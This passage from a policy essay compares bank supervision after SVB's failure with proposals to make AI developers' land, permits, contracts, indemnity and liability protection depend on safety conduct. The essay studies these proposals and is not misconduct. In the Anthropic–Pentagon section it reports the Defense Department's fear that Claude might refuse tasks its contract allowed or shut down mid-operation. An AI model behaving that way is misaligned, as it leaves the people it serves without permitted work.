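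SVB, by contrast, was eligible for primary credit with a composite rating of 3. But its borrowing was limited because it had pledged only about $5 billion of collateral at the discount window and could not move more there in time.

The FDIC set premiums on the assumption that coverage limits would hold. Its estimate of its own loss at a large bank counts uninsured depositors as sharing that loss, so a bank with many of them can look cheap to insure. Once officials decided to protect all depositors, the FDIC became liable for SVB's uninsured deposits, a risk that the premium had not been set to cover.

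### The revision of CAMELS

Almost everyone agreed that SVB's ratings had failed, but they disagreed about why. Some blamed examiners for reacting too slowly to bad management. Others thought examiners had spent too much time on procedures and too little on the bank's finances.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and chair of the FFIEC, takes the second view. Under her, the FFIEC proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years, published in the Federal Register in May 2026. The revision would affect more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

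| | 1996 system | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Management's place in the composite rating | Gets "special consideration" | No special consideration, though examiners may still weigh components differently |
| A management rating of 3 for weak risk management | Practices are less than satisfactory for the bank's activities | Weaknesses generally must result in "material financial risk" |
| A composite rating of 4 | Serious financial or managerial weaknesses | Deficient financial performance |
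| Responding to auditors and supervisors, and planning for managers' succession | Count towards the management rating | No longer listed |
| Factors outside the official list | Examiners may consider them | Only in exceptional circumstances or as business practices change, with a written explanation |

Even without material financial risk, a bank could still get a 3 for management if its financial reporting was unreliable, it had failed to safeguard assets or it had committed a significant breach of the law. Findings from specialist reviews, such as those of computer systems or money-laundering controls, would count only if they affected the bank's finances, posed material financial risk or revealed significant breaches of the law.

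The proposal does not define material financial risk. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned the FFIEC that the ambiguity would cause problems later. For example, if higher interest rates would cut a bank's capital by a tenth, one examiner might call that material and another might not, even though the revision was meant to reduce disagreement between examiners.

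The FFIEC announced its final version on 4 December 2026. The announcement repeats the May proposal's main aim of basing ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risk, and says that the basic structure of CAMELS stays. It does not mention a definition of material financial risk or the threshold for a poor management rating, the two points critics had most wanted changed.

Each agency still has to adopt the final version. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, according to Newsroom America. For a time, examiners at different agencies may therefore use different definitions of a 3 rating. The OCC and the FDIC already made some similar changes in August 2026, when they finalised standards that focus examiners on material financial risks and limit how far back examiners can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

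### The case that ratings punished paperwork

Bankers have complained for years that a financially strong bank could get a poor composite rating because examiners disliked its procedures. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, argues that examiners use the management rating to make banks obey them. It also points out that the other five components already assess how well managers handle each kind of risk, so a single fault can count twice. The institute wants to abolish the management rating or replace it with one for operational risks and internal controls that could affect a bank's finances.

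The agencies reviewed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years, which agrees with the findings of Agarwal, Morais and colleagues.

SVB's case partly supports the bankers. About half of its open findings concerned technology and suppliers, which had little to do with its failure. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that examiners' demands did not address the financial risks that brought SVB down and that its ratings often "bore no relationship to its actual risk profile". The inspector general made a more measured criticism. He found that the teams supervising large banks tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes, and recommended that they look at both future risks and current financial figures.

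### The case that weak management is an early warning

Clifford Rossi, a specialist in bank risk management, argues the opposite in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026). He reasons that bad loans and losses result from managers' earlier decisions, so a rating that changes only after financial damage will come too late. He cites Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, as well as SVB and Signature. According to the senators' letter, SVB also went eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer. It had begun to exceed its own limits on interest rate risk in 2017.

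Hickenlooper and Warren accept that supervision before 2023 was too often box-ticking. They asked the FFIEC to keep the new emphasis on material financial risks but to add "risks that could develop into material financial risks" throughout the text. This would preserve most of examiners' freedom to act early. Bankers would probably object that it would also preserve most of the box-ticking, since almost any weakness could develop into something material.

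Rossi has a more practical suggestion, which is to give risk management its own component rating, based on things examiners can count, such as the number and severity of supervisory notices, turnover among senior risk staff and the qualifications of the board's risk committee. The FDIC could then use the new rating to set premiums. Nobody has yet shown that these measures predict failure, but the FDIC could test them on past failures, as it did with its 2016 formula. Counting supervisory notices has a flaw, because a bank would look safer if its examiners wrote fewer of them.

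In August 2022, seven months before SVB failed, examiners rated its management 3 and its liquidity and sensitivity to market risk 2. Under the May proposal, they would have found it hard to argue that weak management was causing material financial risk, because they had just called the bank's financial risks satisfactory. The FFIEC also asked commenters whether a management rating of 3 should be rare, and require extra justification, when every other component is satisfactory, as was the case at SVB.

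Defenders of the proposal can answer that examiners instructed to look for material financial risk would have paid attention to the bonds sooner and lowered the other ratings first. They may be right. The inspector general found that examiners should have paid closer attention to the supervisors' own surveillance reports, so the information was available to them.

The evidence for giving management less weight in the composite is stronger than the evidence for the new threshold. A lower weight corrects a problem that researchers have measured. The threshold delays the management rating itself until examiners can point to a financial risk, and by then the bank's accounts may already show the problem. The FFIEC conceded part of this in May, writing that bankers might neglect controls that no longer affected their rating and that ratings might become less informative, though it thought this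 unlikely and expected the costs to be modest.

The Federal Reserve has also hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to review the 2023 failures again. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that there had already been at least three government reviews and that the firm had reportedly asked for two extensions. The FFIEC published its proposal while this review was still under way.

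### Higher ratings for large banks

The Federal Reserve grades the parent companies of the largest banks under a separate system, which covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each component gets one of four grades, which from best to worst are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". Until recently, a company needed one of the top two grades on all three components to count as "well managed", a status that lets it expand into some new activities without asking permission first.

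The revised rules count a company as well managed even if it has one deficient-1 rating, which the old definition did not allow. A company with good grades for capital and liquidity and a deficient-1 for governance now qualifies, even if nothing about it has changed.

Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objected to this change when it was proposed. In a comment to the Federal Reserve, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed Risks Bank Blowups With Ratings Changes, Critics Warn*, he pointed out that SVB's parent lost its well-managed status in May 2022 because of its governance grade and would have kept it under the new rule. Supporters think one weakness should not outweigh two good grades, particularly if the weakness is in procedures. That principle is reasonable for a company with a minor fault but fits SVB poorly.

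*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets counted as well managed by June 2026, a sharp rise from 2024. Some of these banks may have fixed their problems, but the definition of "well managed" changed in between, so the rise is poor evidence that large banks have become better run.

### The premium proposal of June 2026

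The FDIC turned to premiums on 25 June 2026, when its board considered a proposed rule on assessment thresholds, rates and adjustments (FDIC's *Board Meeting* (2026)). It was a notice of proposed rulemaking, so the new rates would bind banks only after the board had considered comments and adopted a final rule. The proposal would do three things:

- cut initial rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones
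- raise the line between small and large banks from $10 billion of assets to $30 billion
- take up to 1 further basis point off the rate of a large bank that prepares for its own failure, so that the FDIC could sell it or wind it up more easily

The hypothetical small bank that paid 3.92 basis points under the 2016 formula has paid 5.92 since rates rose in January 2023. The table compares it with a large bank that has an assessment base of $90 billion and a current rate of 10 basis points.

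| | Small bank | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment base | $1 billion | $90 billion |
| Current rate | 5.92 | 10 |
| Rate after the general cut | 3.92 | 9 |
| Rate with the full discount for preparation | Not available | 8 |
| Current premium | $592,000 | $90 million |
| Lowest premium under the proposal | $392,000 | $72 million |

The general cut would make insurance cheaper without giving any bank a new reason to be careful, because safe and risky banks of the same size would save the same amount. The argument for it is that the fund has recovered past the 1.35% of insured deposits the FDIC was aiming for when it raised rates in 2023. But the fund is still well short of the roughly 2% the FDIC calculated it would have needed before past crises, and lower premiums would slow its growth.

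The discount for preparation rewards a bank for reducing the FDIC's loss if the bank fails. It is worth $9 million a year to the large bank. If that bank has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in any year, the discount is fair only if preparation would save the FDIC $4.5 billion in a failure, or 5% of the bank's assessment base. The FDIC's loss on SVB was about 8% of that bank's assessment base, so preparation would have to prevent more than half of a loss on that scale. That is a lot to expect of plans and data, though an orderly sale might also spare the government from using the systemic risk exception.

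Raising the threshold to $30 billion would move some mid-sized banks from the scorecard to the small-bank formula. Unlike the scorecard, that formula measures a bank's ability to withstand a loss of funding only through a charge for brokered deposits and whatever examiners include in the liquidity rating. A bank with $20 billion of assets and mostly uninsured depositors could therefore pay little for the weakness that caused SVB to fail. The scorecard would still have applied to the three banks that failed in 2023, because each had more than $100 billion of assets.

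## Since 2024: public compute, land and contracts tied to AI safety conduct

Frontier developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance, but they want other things that governments control, including land, building permits, electricity, tax relief and contracts. A government could refuse these to a developer that fails a safety standard, much as the Federal Reserve refuses primary credit to a weak bank. The United States adopted a rule partly of this kind in January 2025 and revoked it six months later. Other proposals would attach conditions about theft, energy use or jobs. In 2026 the Defense Department instead used its contracts to press a developer for fewer restrictions.

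### Federal land, with conditions and then without

On 14 January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on their own land (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). Companies would compete to build data centres there that could train frontier models. The winners could lease a site and apply for the federal permits they needed. They would get no money and would have to pay market rent and all project costs, including environmental reviews and new power lines.

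Three of the lease terms concerned the safety of AI:

- **Security.** The tenant had to follow federal standards for protecting the site and everything on it. This included model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it.
- **Evaluation.** The tenant had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, to cooperate on evaluating the risks of any model developed, run or stored at the site.
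- **National security.** The tenant had to take part in regular government assessments of what those models meant for national security.

The evaluation term required cooperation but set no result a model had to reach. A bank supervisor with the same powers could examine and rate a bank but not attach any consequence to the rating. Officials would still have learned something, and a developer might take more care with a model it knows the government will test.

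The terms could have been hard to enforce. A tenant that broke them would have breached its lease, but the order also required tenants to offer their models to the government for national security work. Evicting a tenant would therefore have hurt the government too, and a tenant that understood this had less reason to fear eviction.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 23 July 2025 with a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that he did so because the Biden order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also ended the order's terms on security and evaluation.

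| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| What the state offers | Leases on federal land and a route to permits | Federal land, faster permits and possibly loans, grants or tax incentives |
| Who qualifies | Winners of a competition with 16 criteria | Projects with $500 million of committed spending or over 100 megawatts of new power demand, and others that officials select |
| Power supply | New clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power requirement |
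| Security of model weights | Federal standards | No requirement |
| Evaluation of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |

The July order is still a gate, but the main test is the size of the project.

*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* names the four sites the Energy Department chose. The department invited proposals for them between September and the end of October 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so the January terms were no longer in force when bidding opened.

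The largest project so far is at Paducah, Kentucky. Private investors will spend more than $100 billion on a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, due for completion in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The announcement cites a presidential pledge to protect other electricity customers from higher bills but mentions no condition on model safety. Brookfield, an investment company, will own the campus, so a condition on how developers train their models would have to be imposed through their contracts with Brookfield.

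Progress at the other sites is mixed. In July 2026 the government chose a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). By late August the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The department expected projects at the fourth site, in Idaho, to be viable without direct government funding (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, 2025).

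### Three proposals for conditional support

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones," where the government would help companies build computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts in return for security commitments. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a second proposal in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. Senator Mark Warner introduced the third, a tax bill, in July 2026. The law firm King & Spalding describes the bill in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

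| | IFP | AI Now Institute | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gives | Faster permits, priority orders for turbines and transformers, loans for power plants | Existing grants, loans, tax breaks and fast permits for data centres | An immediate tax deduction for the cost of equipment |
| What the company must do | Protect its models against the most capable foreign hackers | Pay its full energy costs, use renewable power, meet rules on jobs and pay, and report monthly | Get a LEED Gold or Platinum green-building certificate, or an equivalent |
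| Who checks | Government experts who try to break in | A federal agency, using independent records | The certifier |
| What happens on failure | Possibly repayment, as under the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises chip factories | Automatic repayment in proportion, and exclusion after repeated failures | The company deducts the cost over several years |

None of the three is in force, and none requires a developer to show that its models behave safely.

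**Security in return for electricity.** IFP argues that developers spend too little on security because they are in a race. A company that pays for protection against state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that do not. If the government gave faster access to electricity only to companies that paid for security, those companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

IFP's figures show why developers care more about getting power quickly than cheaply. In 2024 a data centre cost about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip in it. Over a four-year life that is $11,250 a year, compared with about $550 a year for the chip's electricity. If the company has already bought the chip, one month of waiting for power wastes about $940, more than the electricity costs in a year and a half.

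Suppose the required security costs $1,000 a year for each chip, or $4,000 over four years. A developer that gets power six months sooner saves about $5,600 per chip, so it gains overall. If the zone saves only three months, worth $2,800, the developer is better off building elsewhere without the extra security. It might also build abroad, since Gulf states are trying to attract AI companies with cheap power and large investments.

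IFP lists seven federal security standards and guides that developers could start with, but thinks that even together they would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. It therefore wants intelligence and defence agencies to attack the data centres regularly to find weaknesses. These tests give clearer evidence than a review of written procedures because each attack either succeeds or fails. However, a failed attack shows only that one team could not get in on one occasion. Security also does not address harm that might result from a paying customer's use of the model.

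Another drawback of permits as a reward is that the government cannot take back the months a company has already saved. It has more control over a loan. IFP suggests paying out loans in stages as a project reaches its milestones, mainly so that the government shares the early risk. If one of those milestones were passing a security test, a developer could still lose the remaining payments halfway through construction.

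The government has since promised much of what IFP wanted it to make conditional. A short version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, criticizes Biden's order for doing too little to speed up permits, insisting on clean power and requiring too little security. Trump's order addressed the first two criticisms but dropped the security requirements altogether. A developer that can get fast permits just by building something large has little reason to accept extra conditions for them.

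**Automatic repayment.** The AI Now Institute would have an agency verify a company's claims instead of accepting its own statement as proof. The agency would compare promised jobs with the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, and promised energy payments with audited utility bills. If a company received $100 million for creating 500 jobs and created only 400, it might have to repay $20 million. The rules would cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so it could not avoid them by moving a project into a new firm.

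This strictness is partly a response to the CHIPS Act. According to the institute, many of the Act's conditions were not legally binding, and officials relaxed them. Bank regulators were similarly lenient in the 1980s when they let insolvent thrifts stay open, and an automatic penalty gives officials less room to be lenient.

Such a penalty would be harder to write for unsafe conduct. Wage records and utility bills exist whether or not a company wants a subsidy, whereas much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from its developer. It is also unclear how much of a grant a developer should repay if it skips one of ten promised tests, since the skipped test might have been the most important.

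The institute would prefer to abolish most subsidies for AI companies, and it warns against using its conditions to justify new ones. This is a fair objection to all such bargains, because if developers would build without public help, the public may be paying for conduct that the law could require.

Warner's bill would deny "bonus depreciation" to owners of covered buildings without the green certificate. This tax break lets a company deduct much or all of the cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. The bill would generally cover buildings that contain at least one graphics processor and use at least 20% of their space or capacity for AI, but it does not specify how to measure that share.

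Suppose a company buys $1 billion of equipment and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the whole cost now saves it $210 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, would save it $42 million a year. The total is the same, but at an interest rate of 8% the five savings are worth only $181 million today. Deducting the whole cost now is therefore worth about $29 million more, or 2.9% of the cost of the equipment. Under the real tax schedule the advantage would be smaller, because companies can deduct more in the early years.

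On $50 billion of equipment, the same calculation gives about $1.4 billion, which would pay for a lot of safety testing. Congress could in principle ask for a safety certificate instead of the green one. But LEED has published standards and established certifiers, and a finished building changes slowly, whereas a developer can train and release a new model within months of an audit. A safety certificate could therefore go out of date faster than a bank's rating.

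King & Spalding think the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. Until the law changes, data centres do not need a green certificate to take the full immediate deduction that Congress enacted in July 2025.

These proposals also conflict with each other. IFP would use national security powers to shorten or waive environmental reviews, and perhaps to override local zoning. The AI Now Institute would make every subsidised data centre follow local approval rules and would rule out gas and nuclear power, which IFP wants to use. Each condition also makes the support worth less to the developer, so a government that asks for green buildings, local jobs and limits on executives' pay will have less to offer in return for safety.

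### Public computing centres

Some governments also run or plan their own computing centres, but a frontier developer would lose little by being refused access to one. The centres mostly serve people who could not otherwise afford much computing power. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives computing time to researchers and teachers. Britain's AI Research Resource has a similar purpose, and its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips. For comparison, IFP cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 older chips.

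California's SB 53 of September 2025 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and required large AI developers to publish their safety policies. That requirement applies whether or not a developer uses the cluster.

The European Union's planned "gigafactories" are much larger, with around 100,000 chips each. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, each would use about a tenth of a gigawatt, compared with 1.8 gigawatts at Paducah. Access to one could matter to a small developer or a university spin-off, so a safety condition on access might influence how they behave. But the developers with the most capable models would still have far more computing power of their own.

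### Safety conditions in government contracts

The federal government already makes some contracts conditional on information security. Cloud companies go through FedRAMP, a federal assessment programme with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. The Defense Department has its own certification for contractors, and the highest level is meant to protect information against groups such as state-sponsored hackers. IFP proposes applying both to AI data centres.

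In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office also told agencies to test AI before relying on it for decisions with serious consequences, and to stop using systems that did not meet the memo's minimum requirements.

Both kinds of rule protect the agency and the people it serves. A developer can satisfy them with the product it sells to the government and still be careless with a more powerful, unreleased model. A 2026 executive order invites developers to let the government test new models before release. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* explains that officials cannot turn this voluntary testing into a licence or permit requirement.

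### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, worth $200 million according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

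| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares that using Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
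| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel designation made under a different law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the department's decision by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The dispute was still open in late November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the department can meanwhile keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

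Both sides argued that their position was the safer one. Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The department feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, and two of the three appeals judges found this fear reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. One can also argue that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful uses of a weapon or tool are acceptable.

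The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin did not consider the company's products a meaningful threat to national security. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. But as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

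So a department can refuse to buy from a developer whose terms it dislikes. The courts disagreed about how much further it could go. Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A government that wanted to exclude unsafe developers could face the same complaint. Its decision would be easier to defend if it published its criteria in advance, as the Federal Reserve does for discount window loans.

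The case also shows why the government cannot rely on its role as a buyer to protect safety. The FDIC pays when a bank fails, so it has a financial reason to want careful banks. A department that buys AI mainly wants a product that does what it needs. Anthropic regarded the restrictions as safeguards, but the Defense Department treated them as a defect in the product. Another administration might use the same contracts to demand stricter safeguards, so developers cannot be sure which conduct will help them win work over the several years it takes to build a data centre.

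### Whether the incentives are large enough

The contract was small compared with what companies are spending on AI. The figures for Microsoft and Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI and SoftBank, are planned spending that IFP reported in early 2025.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department | $0.2 billion |
| Microsoft's planned spending on AI data centres in 2025 | $80 billion |
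| Private investment in the Paducah campus | More than $100 billion |
| Stargate's planned investment over four years | $500 billion |

Microsoft planned to spend roughly the value of the whole contract every day. A safety requirement that cost a developer 1% of an $80 billion budget would cost four times the contract's value, so the developer would do better to give up the contract.

The supply chain designation was a much heavier penalty. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. The company made this estimate during a lawsuit, but it suggests that most of the loss came from customers other than the government. If the government formally declared a developer unsafe, private customers might leave in the same way. Bank supervisors keep ratings secret to avoid this kind of reaction, but a government that wanted to influence AI developers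 might have more effect by publishing its findings than by withholding its own purchases.

Even so, Anthropic kept its restrictions. It may have judged that dropping them would harm it more in other ways, or it may have thought they were right. A developer that disagreed just as strongly with a safety requirement might also refuse and go to court.

Permits and electricity are probably the strongest incentives governments have. If most of the $100 billion at Paducah is spent on equipment that lasts four years, each month the finished campus goes without electricity would waste about $2 billion, or ten times the value of Anthropic's contract. Companies would delay some orders, so the actual loss would be smaller.

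A developer can avoid a condition on using federal land by building on private land, whereas a bank would struggle to attract depositors without deposit insurance. A condition on federal permits would be harder to avoid, because many private sites also need those permits. Before imposing one, the government would have to stop promising faster permits to every project that is large enough.

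## Since 2024: legal protection and state indemnity tied to AI safety conduct

Land, permits and contracts help a developer build AI. Other proposals deal with who pays when AI causes harm. In some, the state would cover part of the loss for a fee. In others, it would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions.

### Losses larger than the company

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care, but it can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The average harm is $500 million a year, but the owners bear only $50 million of it. They would reject a precaution that cost $100 million a year, even if it removed the risk completely. The owners of the small bank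 had the same reason to gamble, since they too would bear only part of the losses.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure AI developers against huge accidents and charge them an indemnity fee for the coverage. He argued that the government already bears this risk, because nobody would believe a threat to abandon the victims. The fee would make developers pay for that protection in advance.

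Gabriel Weil, a law professor, had suggested that courts instead award punitive damages for smaller accidents that pointed to a risk of much larger ones. Trout objected that such accidents might be hard to find, that juries would have to guess how closely they were related to a catastrophe, and that developers might decide to invest in good lawyers rather than safer models.

### A fee for every training run

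The scheme would cover any developer that trains a model above a set level of "effective compute". This is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. It would work roughly like this:

1. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates the cost of each.
2. Every year or so, it surveys experts, including the developers themselves, about how likely each disaster is.
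3. It turns the answers into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
4. Developers pay a fee for each training run. Any developer that skipped the last survey has to wait for the next one before training a new frontier model.

Trout wanted to improve on the US nuclear indemnity, which based its fee on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reward for running it safely. His fee would have the same fault if it depended only on compute. It would reward care only if the survey covered each developer's safeguards as well as the size of its models.

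Developers belong in the survey because they know things about their models that officials don't. Merton's option formula was hard to apply to banks for the same reason. A developer could also report that a risk had risen without revealing the trade secret behind it, but it could lower its fee by reporting that the risk was small.

### Paying experts for honest answers

The usual way to reward good forecasts is to wait and see what happens, which is no help with a disaster that may never come. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An expert who gives answer k then scores

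score = α × ln(x<sub>k</sub>/ȳ<sub>k</sub>) + Σ x<sub>j</sub> ln(y<sub>j</sub>/x<sub>j</sub>)

In the first part, x<sub>k</sub> is the share of experts who gave answer k, and ȳ<sub>k</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. This part is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the prediction was 25%, which scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The second part scores the expert's own predictions, y<sub>j</sub>, summed over all possible answers. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less. α sets the weight of the first part.

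The method works because people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do. In a hypothetical example, officials ask experts whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, and experts honestly say yes if they have seen a serious warning sign in their own work. Everyone agrees beforehand that two possibilities are equally likely. Either warning signs are common and 60% of experts have seen one, or they are rare and 20% have.

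An expert who has seen a sign now thinks there is a 75% chance that they are common, and predicts that 50% of experts will say yes. An expert who has seen none puts that chance at one in three and predicts 33%. If the others answer honestly and α is 1, the first part of the score is:

| Answer | If signs are common | If signs are rare | Average for an expert who saw a sign | Average for an expert who saw none |
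|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do better by telling the truth. An expert who saw a sign gains about 0.30 points on average by admitting it.

For a developer that could save $10 million in fees by hiding a warning sign, the reward would have to rise to more than $33 million per point. Trout suggests either raising the rewards dramatically or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Ignoring them would be far cheaper, but the developer could then raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk. Trout counts on this temptation to break up any agreement among developers to report low risks. To limit the damage from false answers in either direction, he would make independent experts the vast majority of respondents. He would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

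The guarantee of honesty holds only under strict assumptions, including a large group of respondents and shared beliefs before anyone sees private evidence, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). But AI experts disagree about the risk from the start. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the reward for honesty also shrinks when everyone already knows how the others will answer. Trout would therefore stop participants from running their own polls just before the official one, but researchers already publish large surveys of expert opinion on AI risk.

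*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that some dishonest patterns of answers score at least as high as honest ones. For instance, if every expert in the example swapped yes and no, their scores would stay the same. The method also works only with fixed categories, so officials would have to offer ranges of probability and choose the cutoffs.

Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. Even if it works, it can only measure what experts believe. The FDIC could check its formula against hundreds of bank failures, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check the experts' beliefs against.

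### From a probability to a fee

Suppose a disaster would cost $510 billion and the state covers everything above $10 billion, so it would pay $500 billion. A fair fee is $500 billion multiplied by the probability that the new model causes the disaster. The last column compares the fee with the cost of a $1 billion training run.

| Probability | Fee | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | 0.5% |
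| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 50% |

Half the experts could easily say 1 in 1,000 and the other half 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average of those answers gives a fee of about $253 million, while the geometric mean gives $50 million. Trout does not say how to combine the answers. The ordinary average is the fair choice if each group is equally likely to be right, but it makes the fee depend almost entirely on the more worried half. If that half said 1 in 500 instead, the fee would roughly double.

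This uncertainty also makes safety spending financially risky for the developer. If it spends $20 million on a safeguard that cuts the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, its next fee should fall by $25 million. It gets that saving only if the experts notice the improvement and believe it is real.

No state could pay the claims from a disaster that destroyed most of society, as Trout concedes. The fee could still discourage dangerous training runs, but it would then be a tax rather than the price of insurance.

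Some of the money would go back into safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. The government takes the square root of each developer's contribution to a project, adds the roots together and squares the total. It then pays the difference between that figure and what the developers gave. A project that receives $9 million from one developer gets nothing from the government, while one that receives $3 million from each of three developers gets $18 million. The scheme favors projects with several backers because wide support suggests that the research would help the whole industry. One developer posing as three could claim the same $18 million, so the scheme needs protection against fraud.

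### California's safety certificate

Indemnity would leave the state paying for disasters. A liability shield costs the state little, because the victims bear the loss instead.

California's SB 813 began as a shield of this kind. Private bodies, later called independent verification organizations, would certify AI models, and a certificate would protect the developer in court. The protection shrank as the bill progressed:

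| Version | What a certificate gave the developer |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which evidence could overturn |
| January 2026 | A certificate, with no special protection in court |
| June 2026 | A voluntary assessment against state standards, again with no special protection |

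The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected to the bill's first version because of moral hazard. It gave the example of a company that finds serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

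Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update their standards faster. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California thought a good certificate needed no special legal force, because a developer could already show a court that it had followed sensible standards.

The change to a presumption removed most of the reward, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption, and the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

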